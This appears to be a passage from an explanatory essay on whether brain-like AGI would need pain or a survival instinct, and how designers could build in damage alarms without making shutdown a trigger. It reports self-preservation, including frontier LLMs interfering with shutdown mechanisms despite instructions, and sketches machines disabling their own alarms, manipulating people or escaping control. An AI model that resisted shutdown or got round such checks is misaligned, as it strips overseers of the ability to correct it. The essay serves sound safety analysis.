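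Patients with SCN9A mutations are a better test of Byrnes's claim than patients with mutations in the gene NTRK1, because SCN9A mutations affect fewer other functions. People with NTRK1 mutations feel no pain and can't sweat, and *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* includes intellectual disability among the typical symptoms, which seems to count against Byrnes. However, *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease* explains that NTRK1 makes a receptor for nerve growth factor, which many sensory neurons and the sympathetic nervous system need to develop and survive. The disability could therefore come from effects of the mutation other than the lack of pain, or perhaps from repeated high fevers.

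*Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis* reports that in early studies, almost 20 per cent of children with the non-sweating form died before the age of three. That figure overstates the danger of lacking pain alone, because a child who can't sweat can die of overheating. Survival has since improved because doctors diagnose the condition earlier and watch the children more closely, but injuries remain common. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Anhidrosis With Orthopedic and Self‐Injury Complications* (Amin, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-year-old with a broken thigh bone and a history of fevers.

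These cases support Byrnes's claim that intelligence doesn't need pain, but they don't show that it could develop without any alarms. People born unable to feel pain still get hungry and can still feel short of breath. Their parents and doctors also protect them from some of the harm that pain would otherwise warn them about, as when a parent shouts because a child's hand is near the stove.

A brain-like AGI running in a data centre would have little use for pain as a warning of injury, since it has no skin or joints to protect. One with a robot body could wear out its joints without that warning, as children born unable to feel pain do. Its designers could replace pain with regular inspections and fixed limits on force and temperature, or they could build artificial pain and accept that the machine would then find damage aversive.

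### Why some researchers expect no survival instinct

If intelligence doesn't require the alarms, a machine without them might not mind being switched off. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins, who hopes to build intelligent machines by copying the neocortex, defended this view in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Jeff Hawkins*). He said that he could build a machine that modelled the world deeply and didn't care whether it was on, off or destroyed. It would be like a map, which has no wish to go anywhere even though people use it to reach a destination. In his view, people want to live because evolution built the desire into them, and a machine would have it only if someone put it there.

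The interviewer, Lex Fridman, suggested that a machine might learn to care about survival, because a sense of its own mortality could help it get things done. He cited Ernest Becker, whose work inspired terror management theory. Hawkins replied that understanding the world doesn't make a machine want to survive. He compared the worry to expecting a computer to add a register, a small unit of memory, to its own processor.

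The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made an evolutionary version of the argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). Animals evolved intelligence because it helped them survive and reproduce, and they already had instincts for doing both. AI did not go through natural selection, so it did not need to evolve a survival instinct, and its intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

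Zador and LeCun mostly address whether AI would try to dominate people. They point out that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. This is a fair reason to separate intelligence from the desire for dominance, but not from self-preservation, because elephants avoid death as other animals do.

Selection could also act on machines after people have built them. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that competition between developers already subjects AI systems to natural selection, which could make them selfish. But in *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich say they think AI development is more like breeding domestic animals, because developers decide which systems to copy and favour cooperative and obedient ones.

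*Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (Boudry, 2026) extends the argument to machines that nobody has bred for survival. The title refers to the computer in *2001*, which kills most of its crew when they plan to disconnect it. Boudry thinks people expect real machines to behave this way because all the intelligent agents they know are products of evolution. In the version published by Human Progress, he makes an exception for systems that escape human control and copy themselves, much as domestic animals can go feral. After enough generations, the survivors would probably be those hardest to switch off. He suggests that self-replicating AI should probably be illegal.

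All these writers make a good case that a machine won't acquire a mammal's alarms by accident. Someone would have to build them or let selection produce them.

### Every working machine needs rewards

Byrnes largely agrees with Hawkins about the brain. He accepts that the Learning Subsystem has no goals by itself, and he credits Hawkins with influencing his theory. In *Two subsystems*, he objects that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. A machine that does useful work also needs a Steering Subsystem, and the machine's safety depends on what the designers put there. If they leave out pain and hunger, they still have to put something else in the reward function.

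Hawkins conceded part of this to Fridman, saying that an intelligent machine would need a real or virtual body, goals and built-in safeguards like those of a car that brakes before a collision even if the driver is still accelerating. But he expects the machine to keep to the goals its designers give it, whereas Byrnes expects those goals to lead to others the designers didn't intend.

One of Byrnes's examples is a reward for increasing a bank balance. It is easy to program, and he thinks it would work for a while. As the machine became more competent, it might learn to raise the balance by borrowing money or breaking into the bank's website. It would also have a reason to escape human control, since its owners would want to stop it. Programmers might prefer to reward the machine for doing what its supervisor wants, but Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write that reward function.

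Byrnes also thinks Hawkins draws the line between the two subsystems in the wrong place. Hawkins tends to attribute hunger and greed to the old brain and curiosity about the universe to the neocortex, whereas Byrnes argues that all motives, including the admirable ones, ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem. On his view, a designer can choose which drives a machine has, but a machine with no drives can't have a purpose.

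The bank-balance machine has no alarm and no drive to survive, and its reward function doesn't include shutdown. It could still resist being switched off, because staying on helps it achieve its goal and because the size of its rewards may make continuing look better than stopping.

### Staying on to finish the job

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out the argument for instrumental self-preservation in 2008. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) summarises it, a system that pursues almost any goal efficiently has reason to improve itself, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Being switched off would prevent it from doing anything more towards its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the general idea instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same few intermediate ones. The computer scientist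 Geoffrey Hinton makes the same argument in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) about any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals.

Boudry objects that a chess program doesn't resist being unplugged even when it is one move from winning. He thinks this is because its goal applies only to the current game, or even just to the current move. He would give future machines similarly limited goals, such as doing a task only while they are running and always subject to further instructions.

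Another explanation is that the chess program represents only the board, so it can't take the plug into account. A brain-like AGI would have a model of plugs, operators and maintenance schedules, so the chess program's lack of resistance is weak evidence about how the AGI would behave. Boudry's limited goals would remove much of the AGI's reason to resist if it acquired them. Whether it would acquire them depends on the reward function and the training, and Byrnes considers that problem unsolved.

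The instrumental argument also has gaps, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A machine may have several goals, and staying on can help with one while harming another. A warehouse machine that cared about both moving boxes and its operators' wishes might stop when they asked, even with boxes left to move. Thorstad adds that the argument needs further support to show that machines would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would also defeat many of the goals a machine might have.

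Thorstad also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which makes the argument more precise. Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. Suppose these choices give a 50, 10 and 90 per cent chance of shutdown. If the agent values continuing at 10 and shutdown at 0, leaving the button alone is worth 5 on average, preventing the press is worth 9 and pressing it is worth 1, so the agent tries to prevent the press. If it values continuing at 0 and shutdown at 10, preventing the press is worth 1 and pressing the button is worth 9, so it presses the button.

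Thornley proves that, under his assumptions, the agent will try to cause or prevent the pressing of the button whenever it prefers one outcome to the other. The assumptions are mostly standard rules of consistent choice. The most questionable one is that the agent cares only about the outcomes and does not object to tampering with the button. The theorem would not cover a machine that disliked tampering. Thorstad compares such a machine to a dog that finds something disgusting on a walk and would prefer to eat it, but drops it when told to.

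Large language models have no innate alarms, yet *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of tests, despite being explicitly told not to. Different researchers attribute such results to instrumental self-preservation, training that rewards finishing tasks, unclear instructions, or role-play learned from stories about rogue machines. The rates differ widely between models and wordings, and *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that choosing to keep running in a test doesn't show that a model has a motive to survive.

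### What being stopped is worth

A machine can also come to prefer running or stopping because of how its programmers scaled the rewards. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent compares options by adding up the rewards it expects from each, and it counts later rewards for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its value, a reward two steps away for 81 per cent, and so on. A steady reward of r at every step is then worth:

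r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = r ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10r

If a machine expects no rewards after it stops, stopping is worth 0. A machine that expects a reward of +1 at every step values continuing at 10, so it will avoid being stopped. One that expects −1 at every step values continuing at −10, so it will try to get itself stopped.

Adding a constant to every reward usually doesn't change what an agent does. Suppose a warehouse machine earns 1 point per step for moving heavy boxes and 0.5 for moving light ones. To make it hurry, its programmers subtract 2 points from the reward at every step.

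| Option | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving heavy boxes | 10 | −10 |
| Keep moving light boxes | 5 | −15 |
| Stop for good | 0 | 0 |

The machine still prefers heavy boxes to light ones by the same 5 points. But stopping has gone from the worst option to the best, because the penalty applies only while the machine is running. The programmers might not notice this in tests where the machine had no way to stop itself.

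*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proved a general version of this for a family of idealised agents. The best known is AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run AIXI itself. An agent in this family dies when it receives no further observations or rewards and so can take no further actions. The paper shows that the agent treats death exactly as it would treat entering a state it could never leave, where every reward was 0.

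They then considered an agent that already knows how its environment works. If its rewards can't be negative, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, as long as another action offers some reward. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is therefore enough to turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. Designers could prevent this by giving death an explicit reward and shifting it along with the others.

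The agent has no separate concept of death, and nobody has specified how bad death is. Death has a value of 0 because no reward follows it. This kind of self-preservation avoids the symbol grounding problem that Turner raised about genes, because the agent only has to predict which actions would end its rewards.

The results also affect a safeguard that Boudry proposes in the essay on Human Progress, which is to tell a machine that any resistance to shutdown will set its reward function to zero. This is a real threat to a machine that expects +1 at every step, since it would lose 10 points. But a machine that expects −1 would gain 10 points, so the rule would encourage it to resist.

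Negative rewards don't make a machine safe either. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using them as a tripwire, so that a machine would destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it could improve itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous. The warehouse machine, for instance, might block the aisles or damage stock to get someone to switch it off.

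An agent's experience can also mislead it about how likely it is to die. Suppose AIXI thinks it equally likely that its surroundings are safe and that they carry a 10 per cent risk of death at every step. After surviving ten steps, it gives the risky possibility a probability of about 26 per cent, because it was certain to survive in safe surroundings but had only a 35 per cent chance in risky ones. This reasoning is sensible, but if the surroundings really are risky, the agent becomes more confident that they are safe with every step it survives, and only its own death would correct the error. It can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

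Martin and colleagues warn that practical agents may behave differently from their idealised ones. A brain-like AGI might not add up rewards in this way, since Byrnes thinks the brain's predictors come closer to forecasting the next ground truth than to forecasting the sum of all future rewards. Continuing would then be worth about +1 or −1 rather than +10 or −10. If the machine treated stopping as worth 0, it would still prefer to continue when the reward was positive and to stop when it was negative, but the preference would be weaker.

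### Endings and interruptions

Whether a machine does treat stopping as worth 0 depends partly on its training. Researchers often train an agent in short episodes and reset it when the time runs out. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the learning algorithm should distinguish this kind of stop from a real ending, such as a robot falling over. After each step, the algorithm adjusts its estimate of a situation's value towards a target:

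- At an ending, the target is the reward just received.
- At an interruption, the target is the reward just received plus 0.9 times the estimated value of the next situation.

Suppose again that a machine earns +1 at every step, so that continuing is worth 10. If the algorithm records a stop as an ending, the target for the last step is 1. If it records the stop as an interruption, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the same as for any other step. Only the first method teaches the machine that situations leading to a stop are worth less, so it will tend to avoid them if it can recognise them.

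With a steady reward of −1, the targets are −1 for an ending and −10 for an interruption. The machine would then learn to seek endings but would gain nothing from an interruption. Recording stops as interruptions therefore removes both the learned avoidance of shutdown and the attraction to it.

Pardo and colleagues showed that the distinction can change behaviour considerably. In one test, an agent on a small grid could earn 50 points in one corner or 20 in the opposite corner. It lost a point for each move and had three steps before a reset. An agent that recorded resets as endings always went for the nearer corner. One that recorded them as interruptions learned to go for the 50 points from anywhere on the grid, even when they were too far away to reach in one episode. In another test, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps,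 or about two hours.

They also trained a simulated hopping robot that was given the time remaining and treated the time limit as a real ending. Just before the end, it threw itself forward to gain extra distance. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued, but a fall after the time limit couldn't reduce its reward. A machine that knew when it would be deleted, and cared only about its own rewards, might similarly ignore any harm its last actions would cause after its deletion.

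Pardo and colleagues wanted agents to learn better, and did not test whether they would accept shutdown. Their method suits a pause, because a paused machine does go on to earn further rewards. If the machine were going to be deleted, the programmers would be training it with the value of a future it won't have. A machine that learned only from such targets might not learn that deletion ends its rewards. A brain-like AGI would also plan using its world model, and could work out from the deletion notice that no more rewards were coming or that no more boxes would move. Recording each stop as an interruption would prevent the AGI from learning through experience to avoid stops, but it could still avoid them by planning ahead.

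### How reasons affect each kind of self-preservation

Instrumental self-preservation should disappear when staying on no longer serves the AGI's goal, just as a pianist who protects their hands for a Saturday concert loses that reason if the concert is cancelled. The pianist would still want to avoid injuries because they hurt.

Whether an instrumental motive for self-preservation yields to a good reason for shutdown depends on exactly what the machine's goal is. Suppose operators want to replace the warehouse machine with one that moves boxes twice as fast. If the old machine's only goal is for boxes to be moved, no matter what moves them, it should favor the replacement and might even help install it. But if its goal is to receive its own future rewards, the new machine's work doesn't serve that goal, and the old machine would still lose the 10 points it expected from continuing.

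An innate aversion to shutdown might not yield to reasoning at all. Suppose engineers wired an alarm directly to the shutdown signal. The machine could agree that its replacement was better and still pull away from the technician, because the alarm would respond to the signal regardless of what the machine believed about the consequences. Similarly, people holding their breath inhale even when they know they could safely wait.

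The two kinds also cover different dangers. An alarm is fast but misses any danger that lacks its cue. Instrumental self-preservation needs no cue and can respond to any threat the machine understands, including the deletion of backup files in another building. Cannell attributes much of the human fear of death to a similar understanding of what death would prevent. A machine without alarms might be slow to dodge a falling crate but still spend weeks arranging to keep a copy of itself.

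Leaving out the alarms would prevent a sudden, unthinking reaction to a low battery or a blow, but it would do little about planned resistance. Operators could weaken that resistance by arranging for the work to continue without the machine and giving the machine good evidence that it would. Such assurance might also weaken a learned forecast of harm, as happened when volunteers were told there would be no more shocks, but it would not stop an innate alarm from responding to its cue.

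## Building alarms in without making shutdown one of their triggers

A robot that learns only by trial and error has to fall down the stairs before it learns to avoid them, and the fall may destroy the robot or injure someone. Designers might therefore want to build some alarms into a brain-like AGI that has a body, as long as switching it off doesn't trigger them.

The idea of building alarms into machines is older than robotics. Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) recount in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* that the robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* failed to protect themselves from damage because they felt almost no pain, so one of their makers made them sensitive to pain. Researchers have since built alarms into simulated agents and real robots. These machines are far simpler than a brain-like AGI, and their designers mostly wanted to prevent damage,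 so we have to infer any conclusions about shutdown from how the designs work.

### A network that forecasts catastrophe

A machine that learns by trial and error can also forget what it learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that must occasionally hit pedestrians to remember to avoid them. The paper studies deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate how much reward will follow each possible action. Once such a network has learned to avoid accidents, they become so rare in its training data that it forgets about them and has another. A larger penalty for accidents doesn't help, because the network forgets the penalty too.

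Their solution, intrinsic fear, adds a second network. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last few situations before it on a danger list and earlier ones on a safe list. The second network trains on equal numbers from both lists, so it keeps seeing old accidents even when new ones are rare. It estimates the probability F that a catastrophe is only a few steps away. The first network then learns from a reduced target:

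target = reward + estimated value of the next situation − λ × F(next situation)

The fear factor λ sets the strength of the fear. If λ is 40 and F is 0.5, the target is 20 points lower.

In one test, a player on a hill earned more points the higher it stood, but died if it stepped off the top. An ordinary network quickly learned to play well, then began moving uphill every time and kept falling off. With a fear factor of 40 and a warning distance of five steps, all the agents with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs. In another test, balancing a pole on a cart, a warning five steps ahead sometimes came too late to save the pole, so the researchers used 20 steps.

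They also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, agents with intrinsic fear scored more points and died less often than ordinary agents. In Seaquest, they scored more but died about as often, perhaps because the points were worth the risk.

Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward an agent can lose because of the fear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best strategy is in dangerous situations at most a fraction ε of the time, an agent that learns the best strategy under an accurate fear model loses at most λε in average reward. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 0.01, the limit is only 0.005. With λ at 40, it rises to 0.4, which could be a large part of the average reward.

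The algorithm also subtracts the full fear factor whenever an episode ends. This suits games where episodes usually end in death. But if programmers trained a warehouse robot this way and recorded each shutdown as an ending, the robot would learn to avoid shutdown as it avoids a fatal crash, even if nobody had labelled shutdown a catastrophe. Pardo and colleagues recommend treating time limits as interruptions, and recording shutdowns the same way should prevent the robot from learning this.

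Agents with intrinsic fear still have to die a few times before they learn. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach the fear from examples instead. Their simulated agent had to follow a pavement to a goal, and the episode ended without a penalty if it stepped into the road. They gave a memory network 38 short sequences of someone approaching the danger and 38 safe ones. The agent lost points whenever its last three views resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough. An older version compared only single images.

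| Agent | Average length of an episode (maximum 150 steps) |
|---|---|
| No fear | 115 |
| Fear of single images | 61 |
| Fear of sequences, low threshold | 129 |
| Fear of sequences, medium threshold | 135 |
| Fear of sequences, high threshold | 108 |

The agents stayed out of the road for longer when the threshold was low or medium. But hardly any agent reached the goal in any condition, so the experiment doesn't show that a fearful agent can do useful work. Sanchez and colleagues compare the low threshold to generalised anxiety, in which a person treats too many things as signs of danger.

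The older version did worse than no fear at all. It took away a few points at every step, so the agent scored best by stepping into the road and ending the episode. A badly adjusted alarm can make a machine try to end its own operation, like the warehouse machine that lost points for as long as it ran.

### Rewards for returning to balance

Another approach is to reward the machine for keeping its body in good condition. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the fact that animals keep their temperature, blood sugar and other quantities near set points. They define the drive D as a measure of how far the body is from all its set points:

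D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

reward = D before an action − D after it

Here h₁ is the current value of the first quantity, h₁* is its set point, and n and m are constants that determine how quickly the drive grows. Suppose that n is 4, m is 2, and a robot's battery is 3 units below its set point while every other quantity is at its set point. The drive is the square root of 3⁴, or 9. The first unit of charge reduces it to 4, for a reward of 5. The second unit gives a reward of 3 and the third a reward of 1, so charge is more rewarding when the battery is lower, just as food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. A fourth unit would overshoot the set point and give a reward of −1.

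If the robot were also 2 units too hot, the first unit of charge would reduce the drive only from about 9.8 to 5.7, for a reward of about 4.2. Keramati and Gutkin use this property to explain why hunger reduces an animal's interest in sex.

A machine with only this reward function would have little reason to resist shutdown while at its set points. It would get no reward for staying there, so continuing would be worth about as much as stopping. It would prefer to continue if it were short of charge and expected to recharge, and to stop if it expected to get colder with no way to warm up. But a useful machine would also need rewards for its work, and these could give it a lasting reason to stay on.

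Keramati and Gutkin also explain how an animal prepares for a disturbance. In one experiment, a signal preceded daily injections of alcohol, which lowered the animals' body temperature. Over eight days the drop disappeared, because the animals had learned to compensate when they noticed the signal. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A machine whose battery drained in storage might learn to charge itself after a shutdown notice. This would be useful if the operators could wait for it to charge, but if they couldn't, the machine would have a reason to delay them.

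In another simulation, agents learned to avoid extreme states without first experiencing them. They started 30 units from the set point and moved one unit at a time. Early on, they were about as likely to move toward the set point as away from it, so they usually learned that moving away was bad before they had gone far. Among 100,000 agents, none got more than 61 units from the set point. But if 50 units had been fatal, at least one would have died, and a real robot can go from being safe to being destroyed in a single step.

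Later researchers combined the method with deep neural networks, as in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*. Man and Damasio (2019) are more ambitious. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, they argue that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as a goal of its own, as living things do. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they hope that soft robotics will supply the materials for a vulnerable body and that deep learning will help the machine understand its own condition. They also suggest that a machine able to feel could learn empathy, which would make it treat people well.

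Their proposal includes a general goal of survival as well as alarms for particular kinds of damage. A machine with that goal would treat deletion as a threat once it understood what deletion meant, even if no sensor responded. Designers who want a machine to accept being switched off could copy the vulnerable body and its sensors but leave out the survival goal.

### Robot skins and reflexes

A robot can protect itself from some kinds of damage without learning anything. Babayeva and colleagues covered an industrial arm with ten pressure-sensitive pads. Pressure increases of less than 6 hectopascals, a little more than half a per cent of normal air pressure, had no effect. Between 6 and 20 hectopascals, a "pain" value rose gradually from 0 to 1. When the arm withdrew, it stopped its task, moved away, returned to its earlier position and resumed the task.

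The researchers compared three ways for the arm to withdraw. In the first, it always made the same movement towards its base. In the second, the movement depended on the pressure and the part touched, as in human reflexes. In the third, the arm moved the touched pad directly away from the contact. The 15 volunteers found the fixed movement the safest, most natural and most human-like, but thought the direct movement was the most appropriate. The reflex modelled most closely on people did not come first on any measure. The researchers think people may prefer a robot whose movements they can predict, though 15 people is a small sample.

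Other groups have built more of the alarm into the skin. The University of Glasgow's *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots* (2022) reports that engineers there built a robot hand whose skin learned to react to "pain". City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) describes a skin that triggers a protective reflex without waiting for a central processor. This skin can also locate an injury, and its damaged sections can be replaced. *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a thesis on the same technology, compares the response to a human reflex arc.

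If a skin like this sent no signal to the part of the machine that learns, its reflex could not become attached to a shutdown notice. But the machine would also learn nothing from the pain, so it would keep hitting the same door frame. Babayeva and colleagues mention a neural network by Feng and Zeng that predicts injuries as well as registering them. Feng and Zeng tested it in two tasks with real robots. A network that can learn what comes before an injury might also learn to associate a shutdown notice with injury.

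### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

Yann LeCun thinks AI need not have a survival instinct, but his design includes something like pain. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a hardwired module, called the intrinsic cost, that calculates the machine's current discomfort as a single number. For a robot, the number could be a weighted combination of signals such as excessive force on the body, dangerous heat and low energy reserves. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists breaking a hard-coded rule of behaviour as another possible source of discomfort.

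LeCun wants the intrinsic cost module to be impossible to change, by learning or by outsiders, so that the machine doesn't gradually come to behave badly. But a second module, the critic, does learn. The machine stores each situation in memory with its cost, and the critic learns to predict later costs from earlier situations. It works much like the learned predictors in Byrnes's theory, so it could come to predict discomfort from a shutdown notice even if nobody had changed the intrinsic cost.

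Unlike a mammal's alarms, the fixed module in this design can also score situations that the machine only imagines. A carbon dioxide sensor in the brain responds only to actual gas. LeCun's robot could imagine falling down the stairs, predict the damage and give the plan a bad score without ever having fallen. If it imagined an orderly shutdown, with a full battery and undamaged joints, the module would register no discomfort. That would change if the designers added a term for being switched off, or if the robot predicted that the technicians would drop it.

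Later work has concentrated on the part of the design that predicts what will happen. In 2025, Meta's V-JEPA 2 used a learned model of the world to plan a robot arm's movements. It scored each plan by how close the predicted result came to an image of the goal, and it had no equivalent of pain.

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that even narrow drives can make a machine harder to control. A machine that dislikes a low battery may realise that people could refuse to recharge it, which would give it a reason to manipulate them or to recharge itself without their permission. The same applies to pain. The machine would still have this instrumental reason to resist control even if shutdown didn't trigger its alarms.

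### Keeping shutdown from becoming a trigger

The way learned predictors work suggests four precautions. These are inferences from the theory, and designers should treat them as untested for this purpose, although experiments on animals, people and simpler agents provide some evidence about each.

The first precaution is to have the detector respond only to narrow physical cues that an orderly shutdown doesn't produce, so that the shutdown doesn't trigger the alarm directly. A joint strain sensor, for example, should not trigger the alarm when the power goes off. But a detector that treated any missing signal as damage might do so if the joints lost power a moment before the computer did.

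*High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* (2025) describes a robot arm that makes a preset movement when heat produces a high enough voltage in a sensor. This cue is very narrow, so such an arm would pull away from a flame but not from a saw.

*Bio-Inspired Internal Representations of Tactile Sensation, Pain, and Damage for Artificial Skin* (Fukagawa and Matsumoto, 2026) uses a much broader cue. Its program learned the normal patterns of touch from 300 recordings of intact skin. The program treats a brief departure from those patterns as pain and a lasting one as damage, but it checks for damage only after something has triggered pain. This can reveal kinds of damage nobody listed in advance. But powering down the skin might also look abnormal, so the program could classify a shutdown as an injury.

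The program never classified strong but harmless contact as damage. Its overall score for detecting cuts and abrasions was 0.653, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it is far from reliable. These two projects tested how well the sensors detect heat or damage, and a designer would still have to check how the sensors behave while the machine powers down.

Even with well-chosen cues, a machine could learn to fear shutdown if the cues often occurred around the same time as shutdown. The second precaution is therefore to keep them apart during training, so that the predictor has few examples linking them. Before sending a shutdown notice, operators could recharge the warehouse machine, or repair a damaged joint and wait for the alarm to stop.

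Keeping shutdown from becoming an alarm trigger is difficult because people often switch a machine off when something has gone wrong. Babayeva and colleagues note that in standard industrial use, their type of skin stops the robot whenever it detects a collision. A robot that could learn might then come to associate being stopped with pain. Their own arm avoids this pairing by withdrawing and then continuing its task, but an emergency stop can't be separated from pain in the same way, because it would be useless if it waited for the pain to end.

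If operators can't prevent alarms from coinciding with shutdown notices, they can make alarms equally likely with or without a notice, so that the notice doesn't predict them. In 1968 Robert Rescorla found that rats didn't learn to fear a tone if shocks were just as likely without it. Under his update rule with Wagner, if the general surroundings are always present as a second input, the weight of the notice approaches the probability of the alarm with the notice minus the probability without it. If the alarm fires at 30 per cent of shutdowns and during 5 per cent of comparable periods of work, the weight approaches 0.25. If it fires 30 per cent of the time in both cases, the weight approaches zero. But the machine would then be somewhat alarmed all the time, so reducing alarms at shutdown is better than adding them elsewhere.

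The third precaution is to switch off the predictor's learning from just before the notice until some time after the machine resumes. Byrnes suspects that the brain changes its learning rate from moment to moment, and programmers can easily stop a network from learning. The machine could still be alarmed during a painful shutdown, but the predictor would not form a new link between the notice and the alarm.

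This could fail if learning stopped only when the notice arrived, because the machine might still learn to fear the technician who always walked over beforehand. LeCun's critic learns from stored situations, so the machine could also learn the fear later by replaying the shutdown from memory. The programmers would have to exclude those records from training too. They also couldn't correct an existing fear, because the predictor would be unable to learn from harmless shutdowns.

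In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved that some learning algorithms can ignore interruptions when estimating the value of their actions, so they don't learn to avoid being interrupted. A year later, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in a small grid world, where an agent could be stopped on its way to a goal unless it first took a detour to disable the interruption. One standard algorithm learned to disable it. Another went straight for the goal because it estimated values as if nobody would interrupt it, though the researchers warned that a slightly different version might not behave as well. This work was about how agents value actions, not about alarms, and a brain-like AGI could still use its model of the world to work out what it would lose by being interrupted.

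The last precaution is to give the machine many harmless pauses to correct its forecasts. In defer mode, a pause may correct nothing unless the machine resumes with its earlier thoughts still active, as in the warehouse example. The response could also return after a single bad shutdown, as learned fear of snake pictures did after a few unexpected shocks.

Starting the pauses early might help. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that animals are slower to learn that a signal predicts something unpleasant if they have often met it before without consequence. A machine that followed only the basic update rule would get no such protection, because the error during those early encounters is zero. The reassurance could also spread to deletion notices, so operators shouldn't take the machine's calm as evidence that it has accepted being deleted.

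### How an alarm could stop working

A capable machine might disable its own alarms, much as people take painkillers to keep working with an injury. Putting the reflex in a robot's skin makes it harder for the central computer to override, but a robot with hands could still unplug the skin. LeCun's fixed module could also be bypassed, because another module, the configurator, changes the weights of the drives to suit the current task. If the configurator learned to set the weight for pain close to zero, the alarm would have almost no effect, even though its code was unchanged.

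Byrnes describes a subtler way to get around a fixed module. If part of the module is a trained network that scores how happy nearby people look, the machine might discover that videos with certain odd textures score even higher, and then make those videos for itself. A machine could similarly look for inputs that make a damage detector report perfect health.

Whether a machine would want to disable its own damage sensor depends on what it had learned to avoid. If it disliked the damage signal itself, cutting the sensor's wire would be as good as preventing the injury. If it cared about the condition of its body, it would want to keep the sensor working, and it might also object when operators tried to adjust the alarm.

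Even without tampering, a predictor may start responding to the wrong thing when the machine's concepts shift. Sanchez and colleagues describe a related problem in their design, where the agent and its fear memory use separate networks to interpret images. If the two networks interpret a scene differently, the agent may avoid the wrong situations. Regular retraining on stored examples, as in intrinsic fear, can keep the machine from forgetting old dangers, but the examples may go out of date. A test showing that the machine stays calm at a shutdown notice would therefore need to be repeated after the machine had learned a lot more.

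### Whether artificial pain might hurt

The machine might suffer when an alarm fired, even if the alarm worked as its designers wanted. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He worries that people could copy a suffering program many times before anyone realised what it was experiencing.

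Metzinger thinks a system must meet at least four conditions to suffer. It must be conscious, have a model of itself, and have negative states that it experiences as its own. It must also be unable to recognise those states as mere representations, so that it can't distance itself from them. There is little reason to think that a robot arm that moves when a pressure pad is triggered meets any of these conditions. The machine Man and Damasio propose is a more serious case, because they want it to have feelings about its own survival.

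One reply is that detecting damage isn't the same as feeling pain. Babayeva and colleagues call their system artificial nociception to make this distinction. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation alone is enough for consciousness, which he thinks may depend on being alive. If he is right, ordinary software would probably not feel pain when its alarm went off. His view is less reassuring about machines that regulate vulnerable bodies, because they might share more of whatever makes living things conscious.

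Others accept that machines might suffer but would rather control the risk than ban the research. In 2020 Aman Agarwal and Shimon Edelman suggested ways to build conscious AI that doesn't suffer, for example by changing how the AI represents itself. In 2025 Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas proposed principles for organisations that study AI consciousness, including limits on when they should try to create it. A ban would also be hard to apply when researchers disagree about which systems could be conscious. Metzinger can reply that this disagreement is why caution is needed, and that researchers could not undo suffering they had created by accident.

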